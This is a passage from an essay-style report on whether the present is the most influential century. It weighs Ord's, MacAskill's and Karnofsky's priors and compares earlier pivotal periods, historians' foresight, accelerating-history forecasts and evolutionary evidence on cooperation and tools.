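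1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord thinks that values of *h* near 0 or 1 are likelier than those in the middle, which changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2) and lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

He would rather count lives than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so this century counts as about a twentieth of human history. That raises the chance to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with his preferred formula. Modest evidence could raise either figure above 10 percent.

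MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to be 50 percent confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If only three people were ever to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, though one of them has to be. The answer also depends on when one starts counting, such as at the origin of our species or the start of the information age. And the rule gives a lock-in of any particular values, such as Kantian or fascist ones, the same probability as a lock-in of any values at all.

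Ord answered that he would not use the rule for superlatives such as "the strongest" when the total population is known. It is meant for cases where the population is unknown, or where one event prevents later ones. He would adjust it for each kind of event. He also thought that counting lives makes the starting date less important, because early populations were so small. Another commenter compared a lock-in to the first year in which someone was called Steve, which probably comes early in the history of names. MacAskill's most influential time is like the year with the most Steves, which could come at any time.

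If a lock-in happens this century, this is very probably the most influential century left, provided that somebody can affect how the lock-in turns out. Without that assumption, Ord's prior supports only the claim that our time is pivotal.

Ord also objects that MacAskill's prior seems to rule out extinction this century almost completely. Using MacAskill's original assumptions, Shlegeris calculated that for humanity to have a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years at a constant level of risk, the extinction risk would have to be about one in a billion per century. That is hard to believe of a century with nuclear weapons, although Shlegeris accepts that MacAskill's revised argument avoids the problem because it doesn't assume how likely humanity is to last.

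With time counted in centuries, Ord's prior implied only a 1 in 2,001 chance that history would go as long as it has without a decisive period. He admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior" but didn't think it was enough to reject it.

It does weaken one of Ord's other arguments. He pointed out that someone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that his would then largely determine the result. If you give his figure of 1 in 20 a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and treat MacAskill's as practically zero, you get 0.5 percent. But even counted in lives, Ord's prior implied only about a 1 in 20 chance of a history as quiet as ours. If the rival prior made a quiet history almost certain, the weight on Ord's falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 180, and the result drops to about 0.03 percent. When a commenter raised this problem, Ord agreed that it might reduce or remove the effect of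 mixing in his prior.

What survives is his weaker claim that the prior should decline over time. MacAskill broadly agrees, but thinks Ord's version declines much too steeply.

### Does every view make our time unusual?

Karnofsky says that his main reason for doubting that we live in the most important century was probably how unlikely it seemed. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he starts with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on how one dates the first humans and assuming that our future will be about as long as our past. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the probability drops below 1 in 10 million.

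He then takes earliness into account. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10 percent chance of doing so within the next 100 centuries. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for that launch. He put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 percent. To get there from 1 in 1,000, he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong, and he looks for it in the details of AI.

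Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* also argues that the alternatives to his view are no less strange. A cautious person might expect humanity to fill the galaxy, but only after 500 years, or even 100,000. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, the difference between that view and Karnofsky's is too small to see. In both views, we live just before a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up, and we are among the first of an enormous number of people.

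Karnofsky puts the chance that humanity will, for one reason or another, never spread through the galaxy at more than 50 percent. But he thinks a sceptic who is nearly certain of this would have to be far too confident about the limits of technology, what people will choose, or whether they will survive.

The cautious view makes our time unusual only if "our time" covers something like the next 100,000 years. On that view, this century isn't special among the thousand centuries in that period. The sceptical view needn't make our time unusual at all. If humanity stays on Earth for another 200,000 years and then dies out, we live near the middle of an ordinary history. Karnofsky shows that it is strange to be *certain* of this, but not that our time is special on every view.

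### One planet and fast growth

Some of the ways the present is unusual are facts, and they reduce the number of periods that could be the most consequential. MacAskill calculated that even 2 percent growth can't last another 10,000 years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, puts the limit at about 8,200 years, by which time the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size and each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's.

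*More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, by Karnofsky, reports some readers' objection that people might keep making life better without using more material. A gradual shift from steel to software would not be enough to keep growth going this way. Each atom would have to provide as much as several world economies do now, and Karnofsky thinks growth is far more likely to stop first. If it does, and there are few long collapses followed by recoveries, this will be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever.

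MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential, but that argument doesn't single out this century. Suppose we were certain that the most influential century will be one of about 82 fast-growing ones, but had no idea which. The chance that it is ours would be 1 in 82, or 1.2 percent. If we were only 10 percent confident that it will be one of those 82, the chance would be about 1 in 820.

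The fact that we live on one planet works similarly. If humanity spreads to the stars, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation with many worlds, so it is extremely rare to live, as we do, when all of civilisation is within reach. MacAskill thinks this should raise our confidence in the claim a great deal. But if people stay mainly on Earth for another 10,000 years, a hundred centuries will share this position, and each starts with at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the most consequential.

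These figures are close to Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000, and to the 0.1 to 1 percent that MacAskill gave in 2019 after weighing such facts. MacAskill's 2022 chapter gives no overall figure, which *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calls a shame. In 2019, at least, Karnofsky and MacAskill disagreed much less about the initial probability than about how much the evidence on AI should change it.

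The prior is much higher if no fund can last more than about 1,000 years, because altruists then need only compare this century with the next nine. If all ten are equally likely to be the most consequential, the prior is 1 in 10. Fast growth and living on one planet do little to raise it further, since both will probably also be true of the next few centuries.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

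| Starting point | Prior | After evidence 100 times likelier if the claim is true | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | 1 in 10,000 trillion | about 110,000 trillion |
| MacAskill's 2019 example | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent | about 11,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5 percent | about 220 |
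| Karnofsky, allowing for earliness | 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent | about 110 |
| One of 82 fast-growing centuries | 1 in 82 | 55 percent | 9 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84 percent | about 2 |
| One of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | 92 percent | none needed |

The rows don't all concern the same claim. Ord's are about a pivotal event, Karnofsky's is about the launch of a galactic civilisation, and most of the others are about influence. Someone who starts from 1 in 82 has already used the evidence of fast growth, so they can't count it again to get the factor of 100. That factor also assumes that only one ordinary century in 100 would produce an equally convincing case. If one in ten would, the factor is only 10, and Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 rises to just 1 percent.

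## Earlier periods that looked decisive, and how well people judged them

History is a rough check on MacAskill's guess that only one century in a hundred seemed decisive to the people living in it. Some earlier periods may also have mattered more than the present.

### Five rivals

Five earlier periods might have been as pivotal as the present. They could have been as influential only if people at the time also knew enough to aim for a better future.

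| Period | Lasting outcomes that were open | Did anyone know? | Did anyone choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of farming, from about 10,000 BC | Where it began and with which crops, but probably not whether it happened | No | Only one field at a time |
| Rise of the world religions, about 500 BC to AD 700 | Which beliefs and institutions billions of people would inherit | Partly, though many expected the world to end soon | Yes: founders, missionaries and rulers |
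| Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 | When and where lasting growth began, and perhaps whether it did | Hardly anyone | Inventors and investors made choices, but not with this in mind |
| Abolition of slavery, from 1787 | Whether slavery stayed legal for decades or centuries longer | Campaigners knew the stakes but not how far the change would spread | Yes |
| Nuclear age, 1945 to 1962 | A large nuclear war or none | Yes, from the start | Yes: a small number of people |

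The start of farming transformed human life, but it is a weak candidate for the most consequential period because people in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea took up farming independently. If one of these groups had kept to hunting, farming would still have begun elsewhere. The first farmers also could not have foreseen cities, kings or writing, so they were in much the same position as MacAskill's hunter-gatherer.

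The religions are a stronger case because people shaped them deliberately. More than half of the people alive today are Christians or Muslims, largely because of what a few preachers and rulers did many centuries ago. The religions lasted, but their founders didn't lock in what later believers would value. Most Christians accepted slavery for well over a thousand years, and then Christians led the campaign against it.

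The Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. Britain industrialised first and other countries copied it, so nobody knows whether France or China would have done the same alone. Some historians emphasise Britain's coal and colonies, while others point to a scientific culture that much of Europe shared. If growth would otherwise have begun a century later, the delay itself would make little difference over a million years. Which country industrialised first might still have mattered, because that country could spread its values by force. Few people at the time saw what was happening. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all wrote while it was under way and expected growth to run into limits.

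### Was abolition likely anyway?

Historians have argued for eighty years about why Britain gave up slavery. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) traces the debate to the historian Eric Williams, who argued in 1944 that Britain did so because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s refuted his claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy made money well into the nineteenth century. When Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending.

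In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes abolition to politics. Many people in the eighteenth century already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as people today may have doubts about eating meat and eat it anyway. Slavery became a political issue when Britain and its American colonies quarrelled, and the colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade while the British blamed American planters. The campaigners who came together in London in the late 1780s found allies with their own reasons to join. Brown thinks that without the American Revolution, slaveholders in North America and the Caribbean would probably have stopped London from imposing even gradual reforms.

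Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He also says no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure. Haiti is at least a partial exception, because enslaved people there began a successful revolution in 1791, sixteen years before Britain ended even its slave trade.

Brown has given different answers about how unlikely abolition was. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he denies that it was inevitable, but says he isn't calling it "unlikely or highly contingent". In his interview with 80,000 Hours he calls the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely", and adds that nobody can prove or disprove this.

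The historian David Eltis thinks, by contrast, that liberal ideas made abolition very likely. Once people believed that everyone had equal rights, slavery was hard to defend, though people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet also attacked slavery, which suggests that opposition to it didn't depend on a few people in London. But the founder of the French abolition society was inspired by a visit there, and Napoleon restored slavery eight years after France first abolished it.

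80,000 Hours gives a simple argument that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slavery existed in Greece, Rome, China and much of the Islamic world, yet a lasting movement to ban it arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements, just as several peoples invented farming separately. This is good evidence that abolition was unlikely before the eighteenth century. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened afterwards, because liberal ideas and industry were new, and because British pressure left other countries little time to start their own movements.

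So abolition could plausibly have come a century later, but it is much harder to show that it might never have come. A century's delay would have been terrible for millions of people, but it would not have changed the long-run outcome. Abolition was also not secure once achieved, since Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both brought back forced labour on an enormous scale.

British abolitionists understood the moral stakes but predicted events badly. Wyman-McCarthy says that nobody in the late 1780s could have predicted how fast the movement would grow. Many of its members expected slavery to wither once the trade ended, and it didn't. In 1824 one of their leaders, Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years, but Parliament voted for it nine years later.

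Historians' judgements also need some caution. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that historians often guess what missing documents would show but rarely go back to check. One historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States were no longer an issue by 1940. Later archival work showed that they caused friction for decades. Gill and colleagues want historians to record what they expect closed archives to contain and how confident they are, then score their predictions. This could improve judgements about what did happen, but no archive can show what a British Empire that kept its American colonies would have done about slavery.

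### The nuclear age

The nuclear age most resembles what people now say about AI, because experts recognised the danger early. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a group of scientists on the American bomb project warned their government that using one would start an arms race, and asked for international control of the technology. The United States proposed a version of this the next year, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

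During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a few people could have started a nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. He knew how much was at stake, but he didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, or that a Soviet submarine American ships were trying to force to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer almost nobody had heard of, persuaded him not to.

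Whether the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was pivotal for the long run depends on what would have followed a nuclear war. As Ord notes, nobody knows of a way for existing arsenals to cause human extinction. If the survivors had rebuilt within a few centuries, the war would have been one of the worst events in history, but it would not have decided humanity's future.

The nuclear age is still the most serious rival to the present for danger, and the rise of the religions for lasting influence on values. But neither produced the lock-in that many people expect from superintelligence. If they are right, the present could matter more than any of the five earlier periods.

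### Recognising importance at the time

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can know an event's historical significance while it is happening. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it perfectly. When a crowd stormed the Bastille in 1789, even this chronicler couldn't have known its significance, because that depended on the revolution that followed and how it changed people's ideas about who should rule.

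*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues scored each cable on how important it had seemed when written, using 22 kinds of label, such as how secret and urgent it was and whether the president or secretary of state needed to see it. They then checked how well the scores predicted the historians' choices.

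They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cables that historians later chose with the share of chosen cables that had been flagged. A perfect score is 1. The importance scores achieved 0.86 when there were equal numbers of chosen and ordinary cables, but only 0.05 on the full collection, where ordinary cables outnumbered chosen ones by more than 1,100 to one.

Risi and colleagues also built a machine learning model as a rough version of Danto's chronicler. It used the text of the cables as well as their labels, and learned from the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They tested both methods on the cables from 1979.

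| Cables from 1979 | Importance score | Machine learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and historians chose them | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but historians didn't choose them | 753 | 173 |
| Not flagged, but historians chose them | 151 | 141 |

About 98 percent of the cables that the importance score flagged were false alarms, and it missed 90 percent of the cables that historians chose. Many of the false alarms were secret reports of sensitive talks with foreign leaders. The model did better but also missed most of the chosen cables. It gave a very low rank to one of them, a routine message about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people. Historians now see that message as part of the history of gay rights, which hardly anyone would have predicted from the cable itself.

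Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right, but some of the model's errors are less serious than they look. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged. The historians couldn't publish every message about a long negotiation, so these 83 may have been important too. If we count them as correct, 55 percent of the model's flags were right. The importance score is also only two historians' estimate of what the diplomats thought, since nobody asked the diplomats.

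The score was also more informative than its failure rate suggests. Cables that historians later chose were about 43 times as likely to be flagged as cables they didn't choose. Most flags were still wrong because important cables were so rare. A low prior creates the same difficulty for the hinge of history claim.

People do better with very large events. Eight of the ten cables with the highest importance scores were about major events, such as the Iranian Revolution. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) reports a similar pattern in sudden bursts of cable traffic. The two biggest bursts came from changes in record-keeping, but the next ten included the Egyptian president's surprise visit to Israel and the flight of refugees from Vietnam by boat. This suggests that people are right to think AI will interest future historians, but being important to historians is a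 much lower standard than settling the long-run future.

### People who thought their time was the turning point

Around AD 50, the apostle Paul wrote to Christians in Thessalonica as though some of them would live to see Christ return. In 1525 the preacher Thomas Müntzer led German peasants into battle, believing that God's final judgement had begun. The princes' army killed thousands of the peasants and executed Müntzer. William Miller, an American farmer, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, many left the movement. Others decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

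Secular thinkers have made similar claims. French revolutionaries began a new calendar at Year I in 1792, and Napoleon abandoned it after about thirteen years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and drew from this a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

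Some of these people were right that their time mattered but wrong about why. The world didn't end in Paul's lifetime, but his letters helped create a religion that has lasted for two thousand years. The French Revolution changed politics far beyond France, though it didn't restart history. Similarly, AI might prove very important without causing an intelligence explosion.

Nobody seems to have counted such claims systematically, but they are common enough that MacAskill's figure of one century in a hundred looks low. He counted only centuries that seemed decisive on apparently strong evidence. Müntzer's and Miller's followers thought the Bible was the best evidence there was, though a modern reader may not count it as strong.

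### Why history seems to be speeding up

Many people think the present is special because major developments seem to come faster and faster. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber sets out this pattern and then gives a reason to distrust it. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, people invented bows and arrows 256 lifetimes before, and farming began 128 lifetimes before. The gaps keep halving up to the industrial revolutions and the computer. Halving gaps add up to a finite length, so history appears to converge on 2040.

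Schmidhuber then imagines a historian in 1525 doing the same thing. Europeans began printing books in about 1444, reached America 48 years later, and began the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to another 24 years, and the historian would expect a climax in about 1540.

Memory might explain both patterns. Suppose people give equal space to the last lifetime, the lifetime before it, the two before that, the four before those, and so on. A history book written this way would have one chapter on the past 80 years and one on a much longer period in the distant past. Major events would seem to crowd together toward the present, whether the book was written in 1525 or 2025. Schmidhuber admits that he may be biased too, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the climax, and doesn't expect to live long after 2040.

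The forecaster Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people remember recent events more easily, but doesn't think this explains everything. He argues that people are unlikely to have forgotten any of the handful of most important events in 700,000 years. His forecasts also depend mainly on events since the Renaissance, which are well recorded. And he thinks we are unlikely to have overlooked any recent milestones, because people usually recognise them at once, as they did with the internet and AI, or in advance, as with nuclear energy.

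His first point is fair, since nobody is likely to forget fire or farming. But the larger problem is that people may overrate recent events. A historian in the year 3000 might treat the internet and AI as a single event, or leave out the internet. We also can't infer from a list of milestones that people usually recognise them at once, because the list leaves out any that nobody has recognised yet.

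The bias would affect Modis's own results. He assumes that his 14 main milestones are equally important, and defines the complexity that each one adds as

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where I is the importance they all share and ΔT is the time until the next milestone. Shorter gaps therefore mean greater complexity. He finds that complexity is at its peak about now and will soon decline, with the next milestone due in about 2050. But if recent milestones seem close together only because we remember more of them, the peak may be an illusion too. He drew his milestones from several sources, including Carl Sagan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and ChatGPT, but all of them look back from roughly the present.

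### Claims that AI is inevitable

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think many forecasts about AI still depend on ideas like Adams's. They trace a line from Adams through Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving quickly, but thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini think people who disagree about this are often disagreeing about how history works, which technical expertise in AI can't settle.

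They find the same problem in forecasts that look more cautious. To estimate when human-level AI would arrive, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts. But people who already expected it may have been more willing to answer, and many respondents had attended conferences run by the people conducting the surveys. Sceptics can also rely too heavily on a favourite curve. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, though he warned against taking the figure too seriously. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 percent.

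Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects AI to transform society soon has to believe that machine intelligence is possible, that long-run patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. These requirements seem too strong, because AI could begin to automate its own research after a few more years of progress, even if Adams and Kurzweil are wrong about the long run. A later section discusses the evidence that AI could do this.

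Their point about competition matters more here. If companies and governments believe advanced AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before the others do, so the belief helps make itself true. This is an argument against the claim that AI is inevitable, but it supports the claim that the present is pivotal, because a pivotal period requires more than one possible future.

### How much the poor record matters

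It is easy to judge past alarms too harshly, because a warning can be justified even if the disaster never happens. If Kennedy's estimate was right, crises like the one in 1962 would end without war at least half the time, but it would be right to raise the alarm every time. Sometimes people also prevent a disaster by acting on the warning. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their production. And the historical record can't include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to study it.

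These excuses apply to the scientists of 1945, who made a conditional forecast and could explain how the danger would arise, but not to Miller, who did not present his prediction as a probability. Other physicists could check the scientists' reasoning, and within weeks there was a working bomb. The case about AI falls between Miller's and the scientists', because the systems exist and people can test them, but nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion or a lock-in.

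The record should therefore make us much more doubtful that this is the most consequential period in history, or that the decisive moment will come in a particular year. If one ordinary century in five produces a case that seems this strong, the Bayes factor is at most 5, instead of MacAskill's 100. But the failures of Müntzer and Adams are very weak evidence about what AI systems can do, so they are a poor reason to ignore direct evidence of danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev had good reason to avoid a war in October 1962 whether or not it was the most important month in history.

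## Whether evolution's earlier forks favoured cooperation and tools

Some writers look for precedents much older than farming or the world religions. At several points in the history of life, more than one lasting future was possible, and the creatures that cooperated, and later those that used tools, seem to have prevailed. Human intelligence grew out of those forks. If the same traits keep prevailing, the past might help us predict what AI will bring. The early forks may have been pivotal, but they weren't influential, because none of the creatures involved could know what depended on them.

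The argument has three premises.

1. At earlier forks, lineages that cooperated and used tools did better than lineages that didn't.
2. As a result, the intelligence that now makes the large decisions is social and relies on tools.
3. The fork that AI brings will favour the same traits.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) state nearly all of this hopeful version. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit that could think better than its members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue this pattern as a vast society of people and machines, and they think the idea of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong.

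Nobody states the pessimistic version as completely, so it has to be pieced together from separate arguments. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles accepts that humans are extraordinarily cooperative but thinks this came from an accident so rare that AI is unlikely to repeat it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones.

Robert Wright's view falls between those of the two camps. In a review of Wright's book *The God Test*, Scialabba (2026) traces the book to his older thesis that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that this favours strategies that benefit both sides. But Wright doesn't expect such cooperation to happen by itself with AI. In his interview with Shapira, *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, he says that only a cohesive global community could handle the challenge well, and that if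 people don't focus, the result is "pretty much guaranteed to be hell".

### Units that joined together

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the best-known version of the claim about cooperation in 1995, when they listed eight "major transitions" in the history of life, from the first molecules that copied themselves to human language. Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, summarises three features the transitions share in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. Things that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, the parts divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

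Four of the eight show what joining can cost the parts.

| Transition | What joined | What the parts gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | Bacteria living inside another simple cell | Nearly all their genes. Their descendants, the mitochondria, have only 37 left in humans |
| Animals and plants | Single cells | For most cells, any chance of founding a new body |
| Insect colonies | Individual insects | For most workers, having offspring |
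| Human societies | Groups of primates, through language | Much of their self-sufficiency, but not their ability to reproduce |

These cases partly support the first premise. Cells that joined together could do things no single cell could, and biologists count at least 25 separate origins of multicellular life, so that transition was not a fluke. But the lineages that stayed single-celled also thrived. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria outweigh its animals by about 35 to 1.

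The list was also never meant to record the steps needed for human intelligence, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) points out. Critics complained that the original eight entries had too little in common, and biologists now mostly use the idea for the appearance of a new kind of individual that evolves as a unit. Human societies fit that definition badly, because their members still have children of their own and compete with one another.

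The larger units lasted because something stopped their parts from competing, so this was not cooperation in the friendly sense. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg, so they share nearly all their genes and gain little by competing. Honeybee workers limit competition by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay. When such controls fail in an animal, a cell may multiply uncontrollably, which is cancer. Such forks favoured wholes that could control their parts, even when this harmed some of the parts.

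### What small children do better than apes

The evidence about humans is more direct. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where someone had hidden a reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

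| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 percent correct | 74 percent correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68 percent | 36 percent |
| Orangutans | 59 percent | 33 percent |

In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, and the chimpanzees were better at using a stick to pull in food. The children did better on the social tasks, especially at learning from a demonstration. This pattern is evidence against the idea that humans are simply cleverer at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

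*The Long Journey to Complex Thought*, in Discover, reports that one of the team, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, goes further. He thinks complex thought evolved mainly so that people could form joint goals and attend to the same things. If he is right, cooperation shaped intelligence, as the second premise requires.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the children were tested by a member of their own species, with a parent nearby, while the apes were tested by a member of a different one. That would matter most in the social tasks, where the apes did badly. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them and showed them things, so the test can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned. The equal scores on physical tasks are harder to explain this way, because the same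 advantages should have helped the children there too.

### Fruit, groups and brain size

Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size", not with how difficult the habitat was. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found in the 1990s that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. He attributed this to each animal's need to keep track of friends, rivals and the relations between them.

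DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) tested this on more than 140 primate species, a much larger sample than in earlier studies. They allowed for body size and for similarities between closely related species. Diet predicted brain size, but group size and the other social measures did not. Fruit eaters had about 25 percent more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same weight. Finding fruit may take more intelligence, because an animal has to remember which trees ripen when. Fruit also contains more energy than leaves, so it may simply make a large brain easier to feed.

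This result doesn't refute Dunbar, since he measured the neocortex and DeCasien and colleagues measured the whole brain. Group size is also a crude measure of social life, since a hundred animals that ignore one another may need less social skill than ten that form alliances. But the result does mean that Evans and colleagues present a disputed claim as settled.

A correlation among living species can't show what made our ancestors' brains grow, so González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a model in which a growing individual divides its energy among brain, body and reproduction. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it produces skills that bring in more energy. They varied the challenges those skills helped with and calculated what brain and body sizes would evolve.

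The model produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies when 60 percent of the challenges set an individual against nature, 30 percent set a group of cooperating individuals against nature, and 10 percent set groups against one another. Competition between individuals contributed nothing, though many people had thought it was the main cause. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skills has less need of a brain that uses so much energy.

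In this model, at least, large brains evolved mostly because of the struggle to find food. Tools and culture could still have mattered, because brains kept growing only if extra skill continued to bring benefits well into adulthood, which is more likely when there is always more to learn from other people. But the percentages describe the mixture that best fits one species, and a model can fit the data even if its explanation is wrong. González-Forero himself reported in 2024, using a more detailed version, that brains could have grown without direct selection for size, as a side effect of selection on other traits that develop along with them.

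Weber (2023) compared the skull capacity of 193 fossils from the last seven million years with the tools and other objects that archaeologists have found. Brains and artefacts began to advance together about two million years ago, so the fossils don't show whether better tools fed bigger brains, bigger brains led to better tools, or each drove the other. Overall, this research supports tools more strongly than cooperation as the cause of large human brains, though cooperation may still explain what people managed to do with those brains.

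### Knowledge that no one person could invent

Ord makes this second point in his talk on existential risk, where he says that humanity was remarkable, rather than any individual human. If every generation had needed to learn everything from scratch, nobody would ever have made even a crude iron shovel. Because people could learn from the dead as well as the living, each could draw on the work of tens of thousands of others instead of a few dozen.

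The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops the idea in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but they probably didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both men died. Their brains were no worse than those of the Yandruwandha, who were living off the same land. In another example, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors had neither for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them how to make them again.

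Henrich also offers a small model. Imagine two peoples, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and a Butterfly only 1 in 1,000. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has an even chance of picking it up. If *i* is the chance of inventing it and *k* the number of friends, then in the long run the share of people who have it, *q*, satisfies

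q = 1 − (1 − i)(1 − q/2)^k.

The part after the minus sign is the chance that someone neither comes up with the invention nor learns it from any friend. With Henrich's numbers, 18 percent of Geniuses and 99.9 percent of Butterflies end up with the invention. Changing the number of friends shows that brilliance matters little once people are well connected.

| Friends to learn from | Geniuses who have the invention | Butterflies who have it |
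|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 2 | 48 percent | 6 percent |
| 3 | 81 percent | 76 percent |
| 10 | 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent |

The threshold is two friends, because at that number each person who has the invention passes it on to one other person on average. With fewer friends it tends to die out, and with three or more it spreads until most people have it. A small increase in contact could therefore have greatly changed what a population knew, without any change in brains.

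But the model assumes that everybody is equally good at copying and that friends are willing to share. A chimpanzee won't learn to build a kayak, even with ten friends. Individual intelligence still matters, because a creature has to be clever in the right way before it benefits much from company.

### Clever loners and cooperative killers

Octopuses are the usual example of intelligent animals that aren't social. They have about half a billion neurons and can open jars, and one species carries coconut shells around to hide in. Most live alone, and most females die at about the time their eggs hatch, so they can't teach their young. Octopuses show that intelligence and even simple tool use can evolve without much cooperation. They also support Henrich's argument, because whatever an octopus learns in its year or two of life is lost when it dies.

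Ants cooperate on a scale that no primate except humans approaches, with tiny brains and hardly any tools, and they have flourished for over a hundred million years. Species have survived and multiplied in several ways. Cooperation and tools together look essential only for building a technological civilisation, and we know of only one case of that.

Early humans also cooperated to fight other groups. The economist Samuel Bowles (2009) estimated from burial sites and studies of hunter-gatherers that warfare caused about 14 percent of deaths in such societies. He and Jung-Kyoo Choi had earlier simulated populations with two inherited traits, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group and hostility towards outsiders. Neither trait did well alone, but the two could spread together because groups with both traits won wars against groups without them.

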